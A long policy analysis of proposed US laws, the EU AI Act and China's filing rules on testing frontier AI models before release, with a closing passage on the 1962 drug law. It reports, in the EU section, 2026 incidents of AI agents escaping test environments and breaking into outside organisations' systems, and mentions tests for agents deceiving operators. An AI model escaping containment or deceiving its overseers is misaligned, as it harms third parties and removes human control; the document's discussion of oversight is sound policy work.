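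Bullock also complained that the draft did not make clear what would happen if a reviewer found a company's safeguards inadequate. The bill adds emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks and minimum requirements for frameworks. However, if an IVO finds a risk that is unacceptable but not imminent, the developer must reply and publish the report, though the bill does not clearly require it to fix anything. The Under Secretary might try to require fixes through the rules on "corrective action", but Bullock had warned that courts are sceptical of agencies that stretch their powers like this.

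The sponsors removed the whistleblower protections that Bullock had criticised. He had considered them nearly worthless because they covered only employees who reported illegal conduct, whom state laws such as California's already protect. Parshall thought they were the draft's best provision. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. The bill would let members of the public, including employees, confidentially report a serious safety incident to the Under Secretary, but it would not protect an employee's job afterwards.

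Bullock nevertheless called the introduced bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", while noting that it still had flaws.

### The four questions under the FRONTIER Act

The Act requires outside review only for developers with enough revenue and spending. Very large developers must hire an IVO, and large ones need a compliance auditor. Other frontier developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, if at all.

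No developer has to wait for a review to finish before releasing a model. The transparency report is due by the time of release, and nobody has to approve it.

The commerce secretary can stop a release, before or after the model goes on sale, by finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but an IVO has no power to stop one, however bad its findings.

The findings go to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, and the public gets a redacted version within 30 days. Developers can use the findings to improve their safeguards, and officials can use them to decide whether to order another assessment or suspend a model. Starting in 2028, the Under Secretary must send Congress a yearly summary of safety incidents, but the bill does not require a similar summary of the IVOs' findings.

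## The Senate dispute over 45 days of access before release

The FRONTIER Act would let reviewers decide when to examine a developer's models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would instead give a new federal board access to frontier models at least 45 days before every release. On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

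Unanimous consent skips committee work, amendments and a recorded vote. Cruz's objection therefore stopped the bill that day without showing how many senators opposed it.

### Warner's July bill

Warner had already introduced a different bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), on 21 July. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, rather than 45. The law firm King & Spalding contrasts this requirement with the voluntary system in Trump's June order.

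According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to hand over the model's weights and details of how it runs. A developer that refused would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, a tenth of the minimum daily fine in S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill.

S. 5061 has no compute threshold. The text released by Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition would cover a small model built to design pathogens, which California's law does not cover. But developers would find it hard to apply, because a great many models could be modified to do something dangerous with enough further training. A university laboratory publishing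 a biology model might not be able to tell whether the NSA was entitled to access it before release.

### What the September bill would add

The September bill would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. The bill did not yet have a number when Warner asked the Senate to pass it.

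Developers would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security. If a company's AI agents broke into another firm's computers and the company shut them down the same evening, it could argue that the threat was no longer imminent and take the full 30 days. Officials would probably want to hear sooner, since other developers' agents may be able to do the same thing. The FRONTIER Act avoids this argument by giving developers 72 hours to report any serious incident.

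Moving the access from the NSA to a civilian board in the Commerce Department would make it easier to publish testing methods and to explain standards to companies without security clearances. But the NSA has more experience handling secrets and attacking computer networks. The board would also need to hire people who could run the tests, or borrow them from CAISI, which is in the same department and has few to spare.

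### Does the model have to pass?

Warner's bill clearly requires developers to give access, and a developer meets that requirement by handing over the model on time, whatever the board finds. The word "enforceable" could mean that the bill also imposes something close to a duty to pass the board's evaluation.

Whether breaking one of the board's standards would make a release illegal depends on what the standard regulates. Suppose a standard requires developers to store weights on computers with no outside connection. Larch, the invented developer from earlier, could be penalized for breaking that rule but could still lawfully sell its model. Now suppose a standard prohibits models from attacking a utility network while their safeguards are on. Larch's model attacked two of ten, so releasing it would be illegal even if no official had to approve the release. That would be much like the ban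 in SB 1047, except that a federal board would define the unacceptable risk in advance instead of leaving a court to judge it afterwards.

Roll Call does not mention any power to refuse or suspend a release. The standards might still block a release if the board could ask a court to enforce them before the release date. If the only penalty were a fine, Larch could sell the model and pay it. It is fair to call the bill a compulsory access law with binding standards, but too early to call it a licensing law.

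This uncertainty is a reason to write the remedy into the bill before passing it. If senators want the 45 days for research, they can state that an unfavourable finding does not delay release. If they want to let the board hold back a dangerous model, they should specify the finding the board must make first and how a developer can appeal.

### Larch's calendar

If Larch plans to release its model on 22 March 2027, it must give the board access by 5 February. Under the June executive order, a developer that wanted to give water utilities the model two weeks early could have given the government access on 6 February, one day later. Warner's 45-day period is therefore close to what a cooperative developer might already allow. The larger change is that Larch could no longer offer only a single day of access or refuse it.

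The rule might not delay Larch's release if the model is nearly finished in early February and the company needs those weeks for its own tests. If Larch does not finish until 1 March, it cannot release the model before 15 April, which is 24 days late. A delay of that size would not necessarily do much harm to innovation.

Larch could try to avoid the delay by handing over an unfinished version on 5 February and continuing to train it. The board would then be testing a different model from the one Larch releases. Congress could prevent this by restarting the 45 days whenever the model changed substantially, but that would create a worse problem if it applied to safety fixes. If the board found on day 40 that a simple trick gets past Larch's safeguards, Larch would have a reason to leave the weakness alone, because repairing it would mean waiting another 45 days. A sensible rule would restart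 the period for new capabilities but not for stronger safeguards, and would give the board a few days to check any repair.

The bill would also need to define what counts as a new model. Developers update their products often, and a 45-day wait for every small update would be far more burdensome than one for each major release.

### Warner's argument

Warner told the Senate that the bill had "been as pared down as possible". He said every senator he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. He warned that without safety, Congress might miss its chance to deal with jobs, liability and national security, and argued that a serious incident could itself halt innovation.

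The last argument appeals to the same concern as the usual complaint about testing. The government took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor, so it would probably react much more severely to an attack that shut down a city's water. There is a precedent in aviation, where US regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for about 20 months after two crashes. But regulators had certified that aircraft before it entered service, so the precedent is better evidence for Warner's claim about the consequences of an accident than for confidence in testing.

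Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether senators should trust companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to restrain themselves voluntarily when they could instead maximise the value of their shares. This incentive is a good reason to make testing compulsory, but it does not settle whether the government should be able to block a model. A company under pressure from investors might still respond to a bad finding that its customers could read.

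Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed to the safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks. Those incidents support the bill's reporting deadlines more than its 45-day rule, because a break-in like the one at Hugging Face can happen long before a model is due for release. The bill's safety plans and security standards might have helped if they covered in-house use.

### Cruz's objection

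Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said he shared concerns about AI safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He warned against legislating hastily and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

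The complaint about authority has some merit, because a board that writes the standards, inspects the models and decides who has broken the rules would hold a lot of power over a few companies. The same department's export order against Fable had shown how abruptly officials could use such power.

Cruz's "independent judges" could mean courts, which would decide whether the government could restrict a model, or private experts, who would judge its safety as the licensed reviewers in the FRONTIER Act would. Courts would protect developers better against a hostile official, but few judges could assess a hacking test without help. Private experts would know more about the models, though developers might choose the most lenient reviewers.

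Warner's bill could accommodate the first meaning fairly easily. The board could use the 45 days to examine a model and, if it found a grave danger, ask a federal court to stop the release before the period ended. Someone outside the department would then make the decision, and the model would be released on time unless the court agreed with the board. This would not satisfy a senator who objects to federal standards in principle, but Cruz did not present that as his position.

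His point about haste was also reasonable, because the Senate was being asked to pass an unnumbered bill without amendment. He added that Congress should not legislate "in a closed manner", a criticism that applies at least as well to the talks he was conducting.

### A duty of care and a power to block

Cruz was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not published any text, and what is known of their plans comes mainly from Senate aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Reuters account.

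The bill would impose a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and their developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

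Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that one option was to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Larch could answer with its safety plan, its own results and an outside evaluator's report, and the secretary would judge whether Larch had been careful, rather than test its model. The negotiators were also considering the power to block, presumably because a careful company can still produce a dangerous model.

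These terms make Cruz's objection to Warner's bill harder to interpret, because a power to block releases would restrict developers more than a duty to give access. Cruz could reply that he would limit that power through the courts, or that he had not agreed to it, since the talks were unfinished. Either way, the dispute on 29 September was more complicated than one party wanting to restrain AI developers and the other not.

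The talks moved quickly and then stalled. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). By the morning of Warner's request, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce anything before the election.

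### Cantwell's duty to pass

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of Thune's talks. On 7 October she published her own framework, which goes further than Warner's bill. NIST would write measurable standards for models that could cause a catastrophe, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

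This is plainly a requirement to pass an evaluation, and a large change from the Future of AI Innovation Act, the voluntary testing bill that Cantwell co-sponsored in February.

The framework has no legislative text. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that it could become more than one bill and that penalties, civil or criminal, were still undecided. The aide also said government and private testers might divide the work. Tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while a private tester might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Testing would continue after release.

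Cantwell's framework differs from the Senate negotiators' plan mainly in how it handles uncertainty. If Larch's auditor cannot tell whether the model would escape human control, Cantwell's framework keeps it off the market because the auditor has not confirmed that it meets the standard. Under a power to block, the model would probably stay on sale despite the same doubt, because the government would have to judge it unsafe and be ready to defend that judgement in court. Such cases could be common, since researchers have no agreed test for loss of control.

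NIST would have trouble writing the standards for the same reason, and might have to start with those for hacking. Congress would also need to set a deadline for audits, because a shortage of auditors could otherwise delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute makes a different criticism in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026). He argues that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only if it preempts state law, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. The case for a single rule is stronger for audits before release than for most AI regulation, because if two states each required their own audit, a developer would have to wait for the slower one before releasing a model nationwide.

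### Hawley and the coalition letter

Some Republicans also wanted more than voluntary promises. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Josh Hawley called in the Washington Post for mandatory testing before deployment on national security grounds. His 2025 bill would already require such testing, and he also planned a bill on AI companies' liability. Thom Tillis of North Carolina suggested a milder approach in which the industry would work out rules it could operate under and perhaps certify companies against them, as international bodies do for quality management.

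Two weeks earlier, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies had written to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they asked for enforceable government safety standards and mandatory independent audits of AI models. They also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law, which is the opposite of what Cruz and Londoño want.

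The letter calls for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". This would cover the period when a company uses a powerful model in-house, which Warner's 45-day rule may not. It would also be harder to administer, because internal use often begins gradually, with a few researchers trying an unfinished model, whereas a release has a date. The letter does not specify what should happen to a model that fails its audit.

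### What existed on paper

The proposals had reached very different stages by the time Congress left for the elections.

| Proposal | Stage | Outside testing | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's S. 5061 | Introduced 21 July | NSA access 21 days before release | Fines for refusing access |
| Warner's September bill | Blocked on the floor 29 September | Board access 45 days before release | Depends on how the board's standards work |
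| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Reported intentions, no published text | Undecided | Government could block release, subject to court challenge |
| Cantwell framework | Principles, no legislative text | Audit before release and continuous testing | No release until the model passes |
| Hawley's S. 2938 | Introduced September 2025 | Energy Department tests | Developer decides |
| Coalition letter | Request to the Senate | Compulsory independent audits | Not specified |

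The strictest proposals were the least developed. Neither Cantwell nor the negotiators had yet needed to define a covered model, set a deadline for testers or decide how sure an official must be before stopping a release. Warner's July bill shows how difficult it is to define a covered model.

### After the November elections

Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing his bill. Schatz wanted the Senate to take up AI in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Democrats then won both chambers and had a reason to wait, since they could expect better terms in January. Republicans had a reason to settle before then, especially those who wanted to preempt state laws.

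S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and both of Warner's bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will need new committee and floor votes.

The change of control matters most for Cantwell. Roll Call noted before the election that a Democratic majority could return her to the chair of the Commerce Committee, with a large say in which AI bills it considers. Her framework would then be a likely starting point for a Senate bill. Cruz would lose control of the committee's agenda but could still object to unanimous consent requests.

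House Speaker Mike Johnson had promised in September to "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he had not committed to any legislation. A Democratic majority will choose a different speaker. House Democrats may also prefer to rely more on the courts. One of them proposed a draft bill in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That approach would not delay any release, but people could sue only after being harmed.

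Winning both chambers does not let Democrats pass a testing law alone, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and Trump could veto whatever passed. In September he was still defending self-regulation because he considered technology leaders "outstanding people", although the accord he signed that day left open making its commitments law later. A bill that required access and incident reports would therefore have a better chance than one that required models to pass tests. Republicans would probably ask for preemption in return, which the coalition behind the September letter would resist.

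### The four questions for Warner's bill

Participation would be compulsory for frontier developers. Roll Call's account does not give the threshold that would define them.

A developer would have to give the board at least 45 days of access before release. The developer could use that time for its own work, so the actual delay would depend on how early it had a version ready to hand over.

The board could block a release over a bad evaluation result if its standards set limits on what a model may do and it could enforce them before release. The access rule alone would not allow this, and Roll Call reports no separate power to block a model.

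The board could use the findings to check whether developers met its standards and to improve those standards. Warner's bill is therefore closer to regulation than S. 2938, whose tests would mainly inform Congress.

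## How the European Union and China separate research from release

The American bills mostly take a model's release as their starting point and set requirements for what comes before it. The European Union and China already have binding rules, which exempt much of what happens before release. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. China's rules on generative AI exclude development of services that a company does not offer to the public. A developer therefore has to know when its research has ended. This question became a dispute in Europe in 2026, after AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations.

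### Two exclusions in the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two research exclusions. Article 2(6) covers systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service.

EU law defines both "placing on the market" and "putting into service." A developer places a model on the market by making it available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service applies to AI systems, which are products built around models. It means supplying a system to a customer for first use, or using one's own system in the EU for its intended purpose.

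The exclusion in Article 2(6) depends on the model's purpose. A university that builds a model to study protein folding, and uses it for nothing else, stays outside the Act permanently. The exclusion in Article 2(8) depends on timing and also covers commercial developers. Larch, the invented developer from earlier, built its model to sell, so Article 2(6) doesn't cover it. Article 2(8) lets Larch train and test the model without complying with the Act, though the product must comply once it is released. A recital to the Act extends this exclusion to "product-oriented research" to support innovation and scientific freedom.

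Researchers can lose the AI Act's research exemption by accident. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's obligations apply in many more cases than AI researchers realise, because ordinary publication practices can trigger them. A university team that posts its model's weights online may have made the model available in the EU, and would then struggle to show that research was still the model's sole purpose.

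### Tests in the real world

Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. A company is testing in real-world conditions if it tries out recruitment software on real applicants rather than invented ones.

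Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires a company to get a national authority's approval for its plan to test a high-risk system, a category that includes recruitment software. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow approval by silence. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once by another six.

This is a permit for an experiment, which none of the American proposals would require. But it applies to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and the Act has no matching procedure for testing a general-purpose model in the real world.

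### Does in-house use end the research?

Larch started using its new model in-house weeks before the planned release. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly regulate such use. The EU Act does not, so lawyers have to infer from its definitions whether it covers such use.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer also places a model on the market by building it into its own system and then selling that system or putting it into service. Purely internal processes are exempt only if they are not essential to a product or service for others, nobody's rights are affected, and the model does not pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. A frontier model does not meet the last condition, so if Larch's engineers in Paris use the model every day as a coding assistant, Larch may already have placed it on the market, although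 no customer has seen it.

Apollo Research similarly argues that the Act could apply once a developer deploys a system internally, or once staff in the EU use the output of a system that runs abroad. A developer could reply that its engineers are still testing the model, but engineers who work with an unfinished model all day are both testing it and using it. The sensible dividing line is whether the company relies on the output for other work. A developer that kept the model and everyone using its output outside the EU until release would mostly avoid the question.

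### Evaluation duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Either can happen during a training run, so some developers will have to notify the Commission before release.

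Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Systemic risks include loss of control and help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to Fortune. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, so Larch could do all the testing itself.

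The duty to assess risks covers those that may stem from a model's "development". That is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), and even harder to reconcile with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. One possible reading is that the duty starts at release but also covers work done before it. On 22 March Larch would have to show that it had evaluated the model and dealt with the risks, which it could only do by starting earlier, but nobody could penalise it in February. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a broader reading, because they count a model's life cycle from the start of its main training run, but they do not bind the EU's courts.

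### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how developers can meet their duties under Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply either way, so signing mainly changes what a developer has to prove. A company that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards exist. One that doesn't must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In summer 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

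That chapter adds the outside testing that the Act leaves out. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's inner workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

A company can do without them in two cases. One is where the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been through the Code's full process, judged partly by benchmark scores. This exception suits minor updates, but Larch could not use it because its new model is far better at breaking into networks than its previous one. Benchmark scores are also a weak test of similarity, because they are usually averages and can hide large differences in what two models do at their best.

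The other exception applies when a company looked for a qualified evaluator in good time and could not find one. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, the exception could apply often. It has the benefit of preventing a queue for testing from delaying a release, which could happen under Senator Cantwell's framework. But a company that finds outside testing inconvenient has little reason to search hard, so the AI Office will need to check how it searched.

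The first draft of the Code was stricter. According to The Decoder, it called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as a possible tester. The final version lets the developer choose its evaluator.

Under the Code, each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and commits not to release a model that fails them. It reports to the AI Office on each new model, but the AI Office does not approve the release. California's SB 53 similarly requires a company to keep the promises in its own framework. In Europe, however, a company that promises very little must still meet the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can decide that it has not.

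### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model only to check compliance when the documents it has received are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission therefore does not routinely test every model.

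*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission, when it tests a model, to require access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on. This access can exceed what the company's own employees get. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers did. METR got employee-like access at Anthropic because Anthropic offered it, whereas the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

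The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts count against many of the best-qualified candidates, including the assessors now embedded at OpenAI. Fortunately, they do not automatically disqualify anyone, since a ban would rule out much of the field. The Commission's own capacity is also limited. Some 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández.

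If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a company adopt safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. A company would have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

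Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage and it has made a preliminary finding that the company has infringed the Act.

That second condition is hard to meet before release. If the Act does not apply to Larch's testing, it is unclear how Larch could have infringed it by early March. Larch might have failed to notify the Commission that its model had passed the compute threshold, or its in-house use might already count as putting a system into service. Larch could also challenge the interim power itself. The regulation implements the parts of the Act on how the Commission conducts evaluations and proceedings, and Larch could argue that a power to keep a product off the market is too important to come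 from procedural rules. The interim power is much easier to use against a model that is already on sale.

### When a test leaves the laboratory

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The harm came from the testing, as no customer was using the agents at the time.

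Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

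The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers think the Commission has no case, because both incidents happened during testing and Article 2(8) excludes testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

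For a model that had never been released, the Act's text better supports the lawyers' reading. The exception for real-world testing does not fit this case well, even though the agents reached the real world. The Act defines such testing as a test that someone runs outside the laboratory to gather data, whereas these agents escaped from a test that was supposed to stay in a simulation.

The Commission's position is stronger if any of the models involved was already on sale in the EU. Article 2(8) covers work on a model before it reaches the market, so it seems unlikely to protect tests on a model that customers were already using. The duties to assess risks, secure the model and report serious incidents would then apply. Tech Policy Press reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent that got into Hugging Face, so these duties could apply to one model and not the other. Apollo Research's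 argument about internal deployment could also support the Commission's position, though it would be difficult to extend to a model that was only being tested.

Article 2(8) also requires research to comply with other EU law, so the exclusion does not permit hacking. This protection is limited because computer crime laws generally require intent, and nobody at either company seems to have intended a break-in.

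The exclusion's deeper flaw is its assumption that research is harmless, which is about right for most software but not always for frontier models. Testers often switch off a frontier model's safeguards and ask it to attempt attacks, so the model can be more dangerous during a test than at any other time. But narrowing the exclusion too far would also be a mistake, because developers need to run these tests and might run fewer if the full Act applied each time.

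EU law has a better precedent in genetic engineering. It requires laboratories that work with genetically modified microbes to classify the work by risk and contain it accordingly, rather than exempting them. Separate rules cover the release of modified organisms into the environment. Similar rules for AI would leave researchers free to choose their experiments, but require secure test environments for dangerous models and a prompt report if anything gets out.

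### China's security assessment and filing

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. This exclusion is broader than either European one, because the purpose need not be scientific and a company can use a model in its own business indefinitely. If an agent escaped from a test in Beijing, the Measures would not apply, because there would be no public service, but China's cybersecurity laws might.

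Before opening a covered service, a provider may need to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that this duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization". Regulators have read those phrases broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed usually goes through a lighter local registration.

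In practice this system works as a licence, because a large public chatbot does not launch until the CAC has accepted its filing. The Measures themselves do not require the CAC to approve a service, and the older algorithm filing rules they refer to allow a company to file up to ten working days after launch.

What the reviewers look for is mostly content. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. It sets numerical pass marks:

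| What the company checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| At least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

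American researchers say they cannot yet set a defensible pass mark for frontier risks, and China's example doesn't refute them. Officials can judge whether an answer about a political leader is acceptable by reading it, and they can tolerate a hundred bad answers in a thousand. A model that helped with a biological weapon at that rate would be a disaster. The 2024 document tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make weapons, but it sets no test for any of these, so Larch's model could break into seven of ten utility networks and still pass.

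The Measures also regulate services rather than models, so it is unclear whether a developer needs to file anything before publishing weights for download. For a model like Kimi K3, publishing the weights may matter more than launching a chatbot.

Carvao notes that China's system and CAISI's agreements both reflect a government's wish to see powerful models before the public does. But Carvao stresses that China's review is tied to censorship and state supervision, and warns that an American safety review could gradually become a licensing system unless Congress limits it to clearly defined dangers.

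### How long a Chinese filing takes

The CAC publishes lists of the services that have completed filing, but not when each company applied, so outsiders can't calculate an average wait. Officials have 30 working days to act on a complete application for an algorithm filing. The security assessment has no equivalent public deadline.

The best evidence on how long China's review takes is anecdotal. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that a Hangzhou AI company failed its first review without a clear explanation, asked other companies what they had done, and passed on its second attempt after a process that took months. Lawyers who handle filings also tend to tell clients to expect several months. The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, or about 15 a month in between. Those figures show a steady flow of acceptances,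 but not how long each review takes.

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added a general article on AI, which promises support for research along with stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article adds no requirement to test before release, and the 2023 filing rules still applied when Carvao wrote in May.

### The four questions in the EU and China

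In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them. A voluntary code covers outside evaluation, with two exceptions, but the Commission can require a developer to let it test a model. In China, developers must complete an assessment and a filing for most generative AI services open to the public, but not for models kept in-house.

The EU sets no waiting period, but a developer has to finish its own evaluation to comply on the day of release. In practice, a Chinese provider has to wait until the CAC accepts its filing, and cannot know how long that will take.

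A bad result can stop a release in both systems. In the EU, a developer that signed the Code must hold back a model that fails the developer's own criteria. The Commission can also have a model restricted or withdrawn, though its power to act before release is untested. In China, the CAC can decline to accept the filing.

European developers use evaluation findings to reduce risks, and the Commission uses them to enforce the Act. The CAC uses its own findings to decide whether a service may launch. Its reviews mainly test what a model will say, so they add little to knowledge about the dangers of frontier models.

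## Does testing before release slow innovation? Evidence from drugs, devices and AI

Chinese companies that file a chatbot with their regulator can expect to wait several months, and opponents of compulsory testing fear similar delays in the United States. They often call it an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it there. Economists have studied the effects of that rule since the early 1970s. The best-known studies find that it slowed the arrival of new drugs, but their estimates of the slowdown differ, and few measure what patients gained from the testing.

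### The drug law of 1962

The FDA reviewed drugs for safety long before 1962. Under a 1938 law, a company sent the agency its evidence and could start selling the drug unless the agency objected within 60 days, or 180 at most. Under OpenAI's plan for CAISI, a developer could likewise release its model once a deadline had passed, but CAISI would not be able to object.

In 1962 Congress removed the deadline, required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over human trials. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, prompted the law, although the FDA had kept it off the American market under the old one. The harm in the United States came from testing, according to Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. Doctors there had received more than 2.5 million tablets to test, and ten women who took them in early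 pregnancy had babies with birth defects.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what the 1962 law cost. He counted drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 of these a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

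n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X and P measure prescriptions sold and spending on doctors about two years earlier, and N is the number of drugs companies had already introduced. Peltzman reasoned that companies develop more drugs when the market grows and fewer when it is already well stocked. Projected forward, the equation gave about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than appeared. He attributed the whole gap to the law.

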